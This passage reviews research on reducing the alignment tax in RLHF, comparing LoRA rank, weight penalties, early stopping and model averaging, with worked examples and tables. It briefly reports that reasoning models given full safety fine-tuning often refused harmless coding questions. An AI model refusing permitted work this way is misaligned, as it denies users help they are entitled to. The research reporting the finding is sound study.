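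Dropping the penalty saves some time, because the starting model no longer has to be run on every response. The paper gives the saving as 7–20%, but these figures appear to be minutes, and the running times in its results imply about 5–11%. With LoRA, the penalty also takes little extra memory, since switching off the adapter gives θ0 and no second copy is needed. For someone who cares about the alignment tax, keeping the penalty is worth the small amount of extra time and memory.

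### How much rank does reinforcement learning need?

A lower rank may restrain the model more, but too low a rank could stop it from learning. The most thorough test of this is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, rewarding correct answers, and tuned the learning rate separately for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at each rank. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B and harder problems, the learning curves were nearly identical for full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank they tried.

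Their explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches the model very little per response. In supervised training, every token of the example carries information. In the maths experiment, a response of perhaps thousands of tokens earned a single verdict, right or wrong, which is at most one bit. They trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-one adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable weights. Earlier research suggests a network can store about two bits per weight, so the adapter has ample capacity.

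A reward model gives each response a score instead of just marking it right or wrong, so RLHF can teach more per response. If training could distinguish 256 levels of reward, each response would provide at most eight bits. InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes would then provide at most about 2 million bits, which is still fewer than the number of weights in that rank-one adapter. By this estimate, RLHF should not need a high rank either. But the estimate only covers how much information the adapter can store, and training may still fail to find a good rank-one update.

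The calculation also doesn't measure how much a model forgets. Each update's direction depends on the text of the sampled responses as well as the reward, so full fine-tuning may move the weights in many directions that have little to do with what people prefer. A rank-one adapter restricts this movement, so it might cause less forgetting. Thinking Machines didn't test this, because they measured only learning.

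They did find several conditions that LoRA needs in order to keep up with full fine-tuning:

- **Learning rate.** A fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models put LoRA's best rate at 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning, close to the factor of ten that Biderman and colleagues had found. In runs of under about 100 steps the factor seemed closer to 15, probably because B starts at zero and the update is slow to grow.
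- **Layers.** LoRA learned much better when it covered the feed-forward matrices. At rank 256 on attention alone, it did worse than at rank 128 on the feed-forward matrices alone, although both versions had about 250 million weights. The feed-forward version also did better in reinforcement learning.
- **Batch size.** In supervised training on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind as the number of examples per update grew. A higher rank didn't help.
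- **Capacity.** On larger supervised datasets, low-rank LoRA kept pace with full fine-tuning for a while and then learned more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

These settings are meant to help the model learn, but some may increase forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at the highest learning rates, and in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, LoRA did more damage when it covered more matrices. Sun and colleagues trained only the attention matrices, which Thinking Machines would advise against. This may have helped preserve factual accuracy, and the model still matched full fine-tuning's win rate. Their results on factual accuracy may therefore not carry over to models trained according to Thinking Machines' advice on layers.

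mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an informal replication on the smaller Qwen3-4B, again found that with little data, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in both supervised and reinforcement learning. LoRA also again needed a learning rate about ten times higher.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reached a less favourable result. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 17,400 maths problems with a variant of GRPO and tested it on six sets of maths questions. They also tried a dozen alternatives to full fine-tuning, of which the best was DoRA, a version of LoRA that trains the length of each weight vector separately from its direction.

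| Method | Average given in the paper | Simple mean of the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |

The paper's averages don't match a simple mean of its six accuracy scores, so the table gives both. LoRA achieved a little under half the improvement of full fine-tuning by the paper's averages, and none by the simple mean. Yin and colleagues conclude that rank 1 severely limits what the model can learn, which directly contradicts Thinking Machines.

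The learning rate may explain much of this. Yin and colleagues used the same rate, 0.00001, for every method in the main comparison, which disadvantages LoRA if its best rate is ten times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared each method at its own best rate, so their result is better evidence of what LoRA can do. Yin and colleagues' result is closer to what an engineer would get by switching on LoRA without changing other settings. Yin and colleagues also started with a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one, so it had less to gain.

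PiSSA starts LoRA from the largest pieces of the original matrices, and MiLoRA from the smallest. Both had reduced forgetting in supervised tests, but here, more surprisingly, PiSSA's average fell to 0.2% and MiLoRA's to 18.0%, far below the model's starting score. Yin and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly changes weights outside the largest pieces, and that these methods force it to work within them. That explanation fits PiSSA, but MiLoRA starts from the smallest pieces and still collapsed. Until someone finds the cause, it is risky to assume that a method that limits forgetting in supervised training will also work in RLHF.

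### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to reason can weaken its earlier safety training, so developers often follow it with another round of training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability lost in that second round. This is an alignment tax whose starting checkpoint is the reasoning model.

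They used supervised full fine-tuning, with five passes over 1,000 examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with the same one-sentence thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long chains of thought. This table shows the results, in per cent, for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model s1.1-32B. The first row is the Qwen model that s1.1-32B was trained from.

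| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by 31 points, leaving it less accurate than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. Two other 32-billion-parameter models also lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. On one of them, SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy by 8 points without making the model safer.

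The model may have lost less ability than these scores suggest. Training on thousands of short thoughts and refusals might make it stop reasoning at length or refuse harmless questions. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that fully tuned models often refused coding questions in testing unless they were given the opening of the answer. Such a model would still be useless for coding, but changing its tendency to refuse may be easier than teaching it to code again.

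Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the DirectRefusal training with LoRA on three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They applied rank-1 LoRA only to the feed-forward matrices. They trained for ten passes with LoRA and five with full fine-tuning, and tested a checkpoint after every pass. A separate model judged whether the responses to 310 harmful requests were safe.

The paper presents the scores in plots instead of a table. Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but clearly worse at maths, science and coding. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on coding and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on maths, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved a little. A second set of harmful requests gave the same pattern.

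Raising the rank did not help. On the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and maths, and close to the best for science. Training one of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer worked as well as training all three, provided it was the up-projection. Applying LoRA to 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well as applying it to all of them, but only when they were the middle layers.

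The learning rate again complicates the comparison. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 0.00005 for both methods, which may have been too high for full fine-tuning or unusually low for LoRA. Testing every checkpoint makes the comparison fairer because it lets full fine-tuning stop early, but the first checkpoint came only after a full pass through the training data. Repeating full fine-tuning at a tenth of the learning rate would show how much of the tax came from too large a step.

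### Why might rank one be enough for safety?

Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can largely control whether it refuses a request. If learning to refuse requires a change in only one direction, full fine-tuning changes far more than it needs to. Xue and Mirzasoleiman estimated roughly how many directions account for most of the weight change by using the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. After full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers.

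They also analysed a simplified model in which the old and new tasks are both linear maps and their inputs lie at right angles. The new task's inputs contain a little noise in the directions that the old task uses, and the correct output for that noise is zero. Full fine-tuning can therefore keep lowering its loss by shrinking the old map, and it erases the map if training runs to the end.

LoRA has only r directions to spend. It uses as many as the new task needs, r_new, and any left over go into cancelling the largest pieces of the old map. Apart from terms that vanish when the noise is small,

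loss on the old task ≤ C × (r − r_new) / d

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task entirely, and d is the stable rank of the old map. If d is 100 and the new task needs one direction, LoRA at rank 1 loses almost nothing and LoRA at rank 5 loses at most 4% of C. If d is only 10, the limit at rank 5 is 40%. On this account, LoRA works well when the new task is simple and the old ability is spread over many directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusing and reasoning fit that description.

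The comparison depends on full fine-tuning running to the end, though. If the signal in the new task is ten times as large as the noise, the loss is 100 times as steep in the new task's directions as in the old ones. By the time plain gradient descent has covered 99% of the distance to the new task's solution, it has removed less than 5% of the old map. In this simplified model, early stopping would protect the old task about as well as LoRA. Early stopping seems to work less well in real models, since full fine-tuning lost reasoning ability at the checkpoints that Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved, and the theory doesn't explain why.

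Other remedies for the safety tax also limit which weights change, or they change the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, which during safety training freezes the weights that matter most to reasoning. Marchetta and colleagues recommend a similar approach. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses supervised training only as a warm-up, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. DeepSeek's R1 model also went through a second stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results don't show whether LoRA would prevent the tax when safety training uses reinforcement learning.

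They also gave the same kind of safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and tested it on three language-understanding tasks. Here LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. They attribute this to instruction following involving fewer directions than reasoning, but they didn't measure this, and the model was also much smaller than the others. The failure matters because an ordinary chat model is closer than a reasoning model to the usual starting point for RLHF.

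## How do the methods compare when tested side by side?

Most of the experiments described so far compare one remedy with ordinary training, and each uses its own models, data and tests, so the results can't be combined into a ranking. Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers come closer to providing one. In *Speciality vs Generality*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier and a small language model on supervised tasks. They tested L1 and L2 penalties and LoRA on both models, and early stopping on the language model only. The second study is more relevant to the alignment tax because Lin and colleagues tested all four methods under RLHF.

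### The RLHF experiment

They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared ChatGPT conversations, and used the result as θ0. They then ran ten iterations of RSF on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from HH-RLHF. Each iteration used 2,048 prompts with 32 responses to each, so the full run produced about 655,000 responses and trained on the 20,480 winners. They made two passes over each iteration's winners in batches of 32, for 128 weight updates per iteration and 1,280 in all.

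The tests of old abilities fell into three groups:

- **Common sense:** ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), RACE (English reading exams) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks), scored by accuracy.
- **Reading comprehension:** SQuAD and DROP, scored by F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer.
- **Translation:** French to English from the WMT 2014 competition, scored by BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation.

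Lin and colleagues varied the strength of each method as follows:

| Method | Settings |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | After iteration 2, 4, 6 or 8 of 10 |
| L1 penalty | λ = 0.04, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 1 |
| L2 penalty | λ = 0.01, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 or 0.1 |
| LoRA on feed-forward matrices | Several ranks from 16 to 512 |
| LoRA on feed-forward and attention matrices | Rank 16 |
| Knowledge distillation | λ = 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 |
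| Model averaging | Ratios between 0 and 1 |

Knowledge distillation penalises differences between the current model's outputs and θ0's, without directly constraining the weights. Model averaging mixes the weights of θ0 and θ after training.

Every method reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Lin and colleagues compared the methods by plotting reward against performance on each group of benchmarks. A method's Pareto front consists of the settings at which neither reward nor retained ability can rise without the other falling. Model averaging had a better front than nearly all the other methods.

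The results appear only as plots, and the discussion doesn't rank early stopping, the penalties and LoRA against one another. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that model averaging beat most of the other methods, but it gives much less evidence about which of the others to choose.

The plots' axis ranges show roughly where the tax was large. The reward axis runs from 5.0 to 7.0 and the translation axis from 5 to 30 BLEU, but the common-sense axis covers only 53.8% to 55.2%. The methods therefore differ by little more than a point at most on common sense, and some of that difference may be noise.

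Reading comprehension scores range from 11 to 18 out of 100, so the model did badly at these tests throughout. F1 is also lower for long answers. If the reference answer is one word, a correct ten-word sentence containing it scores only 18. Some of the apparent loss in reading comprehension could therefore come from a wordier style, and a method that limited this change in style would look as if it had preserved understanding.

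### Different training for different methods

The comparison used two training procedures. Early stopping and model averaging used models from the original RSF run, in which the model learned from its own latest responses. For the penalties, LoRA and distillation, Lin and colleagues first let that run reach a stable reward and collected its winning responses. They then fine-tuned θ0 on those responses with the method being tested, so these models learned from another model's responses rather than their own.

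This may have lowered their reward. The collection includes winners from the early iterations, when the model was still fairly poor, and a model that imitates the whole collection might not reach the reward of the final RSF model even without a constraint. In the plots, a loss caused by the data would then look like an effect of the penalty or LoRA. A refit with λ set to zero would have measured this, but the listed settings don't include one.

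The refit may also have increased forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses caused less forgetting than supervised training with similar gains. But a model trained directly from θ0 on the collected responses doesn't follow the indirect path of ten successive rounds, so its weights might move less. The refit probably made the penalties and LoRA perform worse overall, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

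Model averaging also had an advantage because it can be tested at any number of averaging ratios without further training. The comparison used four settings for early stopping and five for each penalty, so it could have missed those methods' best trade-offs.

These values of λ are of little help in choosing one for another setup. For the language model in the earlier comparison, Lin, Tan and colleagues used values from 0.000001 to 0.0001 for both penalties, far below the 0.01 to 1 used under RLHF. The appropriate value depends heavily on how the code calculates the penalty. With the same λ, a penalty that adds up the changes in a model with 3 billion weights is 3 billion times as strong as one that averages them.

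### The odd result for LoRA

When LoRA covered only the feed-forward matrices, rank 512 was the only rank that gave a reasonable reward. When it covered the attention matrices as well, rank 16 was enough. The number of trained weights can't explain this. OpenLLaMA-3B has 26 layers with a width of 3,200, which widens to 8,640 inside the feed-forward part. At rank 512 on the three feed-forward matrices of every layer, LoRA trains

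26 × 3 × 512 × (3,200 + 8,640) ≈ 473 million

numbers, about a fifth as many as the matrices themselves contain. At rank 16 on those matrices and the four attention matrices, it trains only about 25 million.

Later findings support applying LoRA to the feed-forward matrices. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned better there than on attention, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman made reasoning models safe with rank-1 LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone.

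A learning rate too low for LoRA could explain why low ranks gained so little reward. In RSF, Lin and colleagues used 0.00001 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. This doesn't explain why rank 512 did better, because two effects of raising the rank cancel out. Adam moves each entry of LoRA's two matrices by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the rank, so an update made of 512 pairs of directions could grow up to 32 times as fast as one made of 16. But they list α as 32 for all these ranks, so the multiplier α/r is 32 times smaller at rank 512 (1/16) than at rank 16 (2). Nor does a low learning rate easily explain why adding the attention matrices made rank 16 sufficient. Testing the explanation would require a run at a higher rate.

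In their PPO experiments, Lin and colleagues used rank 16 for LoRA and gave it ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. They plotted this LoRA model, with three strengths of KL penalty, alongside early stopping and model averaging. The plot covers only reading comprehension, and they discuss it only in relation to the KL penalty, so it doesn't settle how LoRA compares with early stopping.

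### How model averaging works

If s is the share of the starting checkpoint, the averaged weights are

θ_avg = sθ0 + (1 − s)θ

With s at 0.2, a weight that RLHF moved from 1.0 to 1.5 ends at 1.4. Every change shrinks by the same fraction, whereas an L2 penalty shrinks some changes more than others. Trying another value of s requires another round of testing but no more training. LoRA makes this simpler, because multiplying the adapter by 1 − s has the same effect.

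Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which they found consistently reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment. Their printed formula applies the ratio to the model after RLHF, so 0.2 would mean 20% of θ and 80% of θ0, but their results only make sense if the mixture is 80% θ and 20% θ0. Their plot for ratios from 0.2 to 0.4 covers rewards of 6.6 to 7.0, the top of the range in the main comparison, and a mixture made mostly of θ0 would be unlikely to score that high.

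The earlier study's language model shows the same reversal. A ratio of 0.2 gave 43.2% on the new medical task, close to the fully trained model's 44.1%, and a ratio of 0.8 gave 31.9%, close to the original model's 28.3%. The recommendation is almost certainly to keep 80% of the change that RLHF made, whereas following the formula as printed would remove most of the alignment.

A rough calculation shows why a small share of θ0 can be such a good bargain. Suppose that reward falls with the squared distance from θ, and old abilities fall with the squared distance from θ0. Averaging with a share s then gives up s² of the reward gain and leaves (1 − s)² of the tax:

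| Share of θ0 | Reward gain kept | Tax remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 16% |

At a share of 0.2, the model loses 4% of the gain and avoids 36% of the tax. These figures assume that θ is at the peak of the reward. If training stopped while the reward was still climbing steadily, the model would lose closer to 20% of the gain at the same share.

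### Why averaging might do better than a compromise

Lin and colleagues explain why averaging works in terms of features, the properties of an input that a model uses to determine its output. Two models can recognise a dog by different features, such as its shape and the texture of its coat. An averaged model can use both, so it is less likely to fail when one is misleading.

They analysed a simplified classifier in which each of two models relies on n features, n_o of which they share, and each feature fails with some fixed probability. If the two models' tasks are similar, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with

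2n² / (n + n_o)

features. With 20 features each and 5 in common, that is 32. With no overlap it is 40, and with complete overlap it is 20, so averaging then brings no benefit. If the tasks have nothing in common, the other model's features are no help either, and accuracy stays as it was.

To apply this to RLHF, they treat θ0 as the model good at the old benchmarks and θ as the one good at alignment. They argue that the two tasks are most alike in the early layers, which handle things like word meaning, so averaging should help most there. To test this, they divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. They saw the same pattern after DPO and PPO.

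The theory predicted this result, but it doesn't explain why averaging usually lowers reward in the real model, because in the simplified classifier averaging never makes either task worse. A simpler possible explanation for the early layers is that RLHF made changes there that hurt performance on everything, and averaging undid some of them.

Because the layers behaved differently, Lin and colleagues refined the method into heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each of the three parts its own share of θ0 while keeping the mean share fixed. They collected about 2,000 high-reward responses generated by θ and searched for the shares that made those responses most probable. This needs no data from the old tasks. Dividing the model into six or nine parts raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because more adjustable shares allowed more over-fitting to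 reward.

They also tried HMA with a ratio of 0.2 on two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models, which Hugging Face had trained with DPO. GPT-4 judged how often each model's responses beat GPT-4's own. Each cell gives the score without HMA, then the score with it:

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% / 9.32% | 11.3% / 11.5% |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.47 / 38.93 | 41.15 / 42.45 |
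| Common sense | 66.34% / 66.55% | 66.3% / 66.4% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 / 37.23 | 38.09 / 38.71 |

Every number improves slightly, but the gains in win rate are about the size of the sampling error or smaller. In the table, averaging in some of θ0 did no visible harm to alignment in models larger than OpenLLaMA-3B. These tests did not include early stopping, penalties or LoRA, so the most important comparison for choosing among them still comes from one small model.

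### Supervised comparisons with exact scores

The earlier study is less relevant to RLHF, but it gives exact scores. Lin, Tan and colleagues trained CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, to classify the photographs in ImageNet. They then tested it on five variants of ImageNet, including sketches and objects seen from unusual angles. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of their settings:

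| Method | ImageNet | Average on the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5 | 53.8 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.0001 | 79.9 | 61.6 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.00001 | 81.8 | 59.1 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.01 | 81.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 79.6 | 56.9 |
| Knowledge distillation, λ = 0.003 | 82.5 | 62.2 |
| Model averaging, 40% original weights | 82.4 | 61.9 |

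At the same accuracy on ImageNet, the L1 and L2 penalties differed by a tenth of a point on the variants, so concentrating the weight changes (L1) or spreading them out (L2) made almost no difference here. Both penalties did better than LoRA. At rank 32, LoRA learned about as much as the model with the stronger L1 penalty but scored almost five points lower on the variants. Model averaging did better than either penalty, as it did under RLHF, and distillation did as well as model averaging.

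On DomainNet, a second collection of images, LoRA scored lower than full fine-tuning both on the images it trained on (96.1% against 99.0%) and on other styles (50.2% against 50.8%). Again, the published settings list one learning rate per dataset and no separate one for LoRA.

These scores only partly measure forgetting. The variants contain the same kinds of object as ImageNet, so training on ImageNet can also improve the model's performance on them. This is presumably why several methods scored above the original 58.3%.

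Lin, Tan and colleagues trained Galactica-1.3B, a language model that Meta had already trained on scientific text, on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Full fine-tuning scored 44.1%, the L2 penalty between 41.1% and 41.9%, and the L1 penalty at most 40.1%. LoRA, applied to two attention matrices per layer, scored at most 35.9% at any rank from 4 to 16. It also preserved less of the model's ability to follow general instructions than the other methods.

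The ranking changed on PubMedQA, another medical dataset, where LoRA learned the new task about as well as full fine-tuning and forgot less than model averaging. Lin, Tan and colleagues suspect that a low-rank update suits PubMedQA better, and that on MedMCQA LoRA had to make very large changes in the few directions available to it, which caused more forgetting. But they did not measure the size of the updates. Too low a learning rate would also explain the poor accuracy on MedMCQA, but would be unlikely to explain the extra forgetting.

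Tests of early stopping on MedMCQA used three learning rates. At 0.00002, accuracy on the new task was high, but the model quickly got worse at following instructions. At 0.000005 and 0.000001, the model forgot much less but also learned less. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start reduced the early drop in instruction following but did not change the final result. No checkpoint from these runs gave a better trade-off than model averaging.

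### Does the ranking hold up?

In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) merged DPO-trained models with their starting checkpoints once, after training. Merging brought a model's average benchmark score back above that of its starting checkpoint. That supports averaging, but the model's scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, where a strong language model judges the responses, dropped significantly. Lin and colleagues had found a ratio at which averaging seemed to have no drawback. The two findings may be compatible, because Lu and colleagues used merging methods that also discard some of the weight changes, and a smaller share of the starting checkpoint might have reduced the drop.

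Their own proposal is to merge at every step of training. The simpler of their two versions, OnDARE, changes the weights by

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + (1 − α)F(u) + αF(θ0 − θ_pre)

Here u is the step that an ordinary optimiser such as Adam would take, and θ_pre is the weights before supervised fine-tuning. F keeps each entry with probability p and sets the rest to zero, and α controls the balance between the two parts. The method needs both θ_pre and θ0, but no old text.

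Lu and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 61,000 preference pairs. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other abilities, as well as the two conversation tests. They report that OnDARE did better overall than every regularisation method and every one-off merge in their comparison. If that result holds, one-off averaging is not the best method available without pre-training data.

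OnDARE also works differently from a penalty that pulls the weights back toward their starting point, θ0. At every step, however far the weights have moved, its added term pushes them further in the direction that supervised fine-tuning had already taken. After T steps, the pushes add up to about αpT times the whole change made by supervised fine-tuning, so a strong setting or a long run could carry the model well past θ0.

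No ranking of early stopping, penalties and LoRA has held across experiments. CLIP did better with an L2 penalty than with LoRA, but in the 2026 test on factual questions, LoRA kept 2.5 points more of the old knowledge than L2 did, and both learned the new facts equally well. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, LoRA beat a shorter run of full fine-tuning on coding questions but not on maths questions. All of these experiments used supervised tasks, and several used a learning rate that probably didn't suit LoRA.

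## Why does keeping more of the old abilities cost reward?

A model with only two weights can show why keeping old abilities usually lowers reward. It may also explain why early stopping, penalties and LoRA rank differently in different experiments.

### Two weights and two tasks

Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances that the two weights have moved from θ0. The loss on the new task, which stands for the reward still to be gained, is

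L = ½ [ 1 × (d₁ − 1)² + 0.1 × (d₂ − 1)² ]

Reward is highest when both weights have moved by 1. The new task's curvature, h, is 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, so the first matters ten times as much to reward. We call them the steep weight and the shallow weight. At θ0 the loss is 0.55, and the steep weight accounts for 0.5 of it.

Forgetting is the rise in the loss on an old task:

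½ (F₁d₁² + F₂d₂²)

F₁ and F₂ are the curvatures of the old task's loss with respect to the two weights. As in elastic weight consolidation, this assumes θ0 is at or near a minimum of the old loss, so any movement does harm. It also assumes the two weights affect the old task separately.

The model does best on the new task at (1, 1) and on the old one at (0, 0), so it can't do its best on both. The tasks conflict only over weights that matter to both. If F is zero for a weight, moving it doesn't hurt the old task, and if h is zero, moving it doesn't increase reward.

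The more of its old abilities a model has kept, the more reward it loses by keeping still more. With F = (1, 1), a model that has trained all the way to (1, 1) has a forgetting of 1. Pulling both weights back to 0.9 raises the new loss by 0.0055 and reduces forgetting by 0.19. Pulling a model back from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.1) raises the new loss by 0.094 and reduces forgetting by 0.03, so avoiding each unit of forgetting sacrifices about a hundred times as much reward. This happens because a loss is nearly flat around its minimum. A small retreat from the reward's peak loses very little reward, and a small departure from θ0 causes very little forgetting.

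*Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) proves that such a trade-off exists for two linear regression tasks learned in sequence. A stronger L2 penalty toward the first task's solution reduces forgetting but makes the model slower to learn the second task. Forgetting can be catastrophic when the tasks are dissimilar, and even a well-tuned penalty only partly prevents it.

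### How far each method moves the weights

Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies a weight's remaining distance to the optimum by 1 − ηh. A penalty moves the final resting point to where its pull balances the reward's pull, h(1 − d). The displacements are therefore:

- early stopping after t steps: 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ
- L2 penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance: h / (h + λ)
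- L1 penalty: 1 − λ/h, or zero if that is negative

An adapter that can change only the steep weight will stand in for LoRA's limit on rank. It ends at (1, 0).

To compare the methods, we set the first three so that each moves the steep weight by 0.9375. This takes four steps at η = 0.5, an L2 penalty with λ = 1/15, or an L1 penalty with λ = 1/16. The last three columns show forgetting for three old tasks with different curvatures.

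| Method | Steep weight | Shallow weight | New loss left | F = (1, 1) | F = (1, 10) | F = (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Early stopping | 0.938 | 0.185 | 0.035 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 4.41 |
| L1 penalty | 0.938 | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.51 | 1.14 | 4.46 |
| L2 penalty | 0.938 | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.62 | 2.24 | 4.57 |
| Adapter | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

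The adapter forgets less than any other method when the old task depends mainly on the shallow weight, which the adapter can't change. When the old task depends mainly on the steep weight, the adapter forgets more than any method except full training. The L2 penalty causes nearly four times as much forgetting as early stopping in the F = (1, 10) column, but only 4% more in the last column.

So the ranking depends on F, which doesn't appear in any of the formulas for displacement. Early stopping, plain penalties and LoRA use no information about which weights the old task needs. Elastic weight consolidation gets this information by estimating F from data.

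The example favors the adapter because the adapter can change the weight that matters more to reward. An adapter that could change only the shallow weight would end at (0, 1) with 0.5 of the new loss left, and would have gained hardly any reward.

### The same comparison at equal reward

The table compares methods that have not learned equally much, a flaw shared by many real experiments. The L2 penalty causes more forgetting than early stopping partly because it leaves less than a third as much of the new loss. For a fairer comparison, we can adjust the penalties until they leave the same new loss as early stopping, 0.035. We have to exclude the adapter because it can't get below 0.05, but we can replace it with model averaging, which shrinks both displacements by the same fraction.

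| Method | Displacements | F = (1, 1) | F = (1, 10) | F = (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, 4 steps | (0.94, 0.19) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 4.41 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.080 | (0.92, 0.20) | 0.44 | 0.63 | 4.25 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.195 | (0.84, 0.34) | 0.41 | 0.93 | 3.56 |
| Averaging, 25% of θ0 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.56 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Least forgetting possible | varies with F | 0.41 | 0.61 | 3.07 |

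At equal reward, the L2 penalty goes from producing the most forgetting to the least in the F = (1, 1) column. In that column, the old task's curvature is the same in every direction, so forgetting is proportional to the squared distance from the original weights. The L2 penalty limits this squared distance directly, so no other method can produce less forgetting at the same reward.

Early stopping comes within 1% of the minimum when the old task depends mostly on the weight that hardly affects reward. Averaging reaches the minimum when the old task's curvatures are in the same proportion as the new task's, so each weight has the same relative importance to both tasks. Elastic weight consolidation would reach the minimum in every column if it used the exact F.

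Averaging had the best trade-off in most of the RLHF comparisons by Lin and colleagues. The example suggests a possible reason: the weights that matter most to reward may also matter most to translation and reading comprehension. This is a guess, because Lin and colleagues didn't measure curvature. They also leave open how small the alignment tax could be in theory. The last row gives that minimum for the two-weight model, but calculating it requires F.

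### Early stopping as an approximate L2 penalty

Early stopping and an L2 penalty both restrain the shallow weight more than the steep one, and people often treat them as near equivalents. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), gives the standard argument. The two methods reach the same point if, for every direction,

(1 − ηh)ᵗ = λ / (h + λ)

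When all the curvatures are small, this reduces to λ ≈ 1/(ηt), so doubling the number of steps is like halving the penalty strength. The chapter derives this for weights that start at zero, but notes that the argument works for any starting point, so it also applies to θ0.

The derivation assumes a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent, and curvatures h far below both 1/η and λ. The example shows how much it matters that h is far below λ. Four steps at η = 0.5 should correspond to λ = 0.5. To match early stopping exactly, the shallow weight needs λ = 0.44, which is close, but the steep weight needs λ = 0.067.

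Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare early stopping with an L2 penalty in linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic, using infinitely small training steps. Training for time t moves the model a fraction 1 − e^(−th) of the way to the minimum in a direction with curvature h, while an L2 penalty of strength λ moves it a fraction h/(h + λ). They point out that no choice of λ makes these fractions equal for every h, so early stopping is never exactly an L2 penalty.

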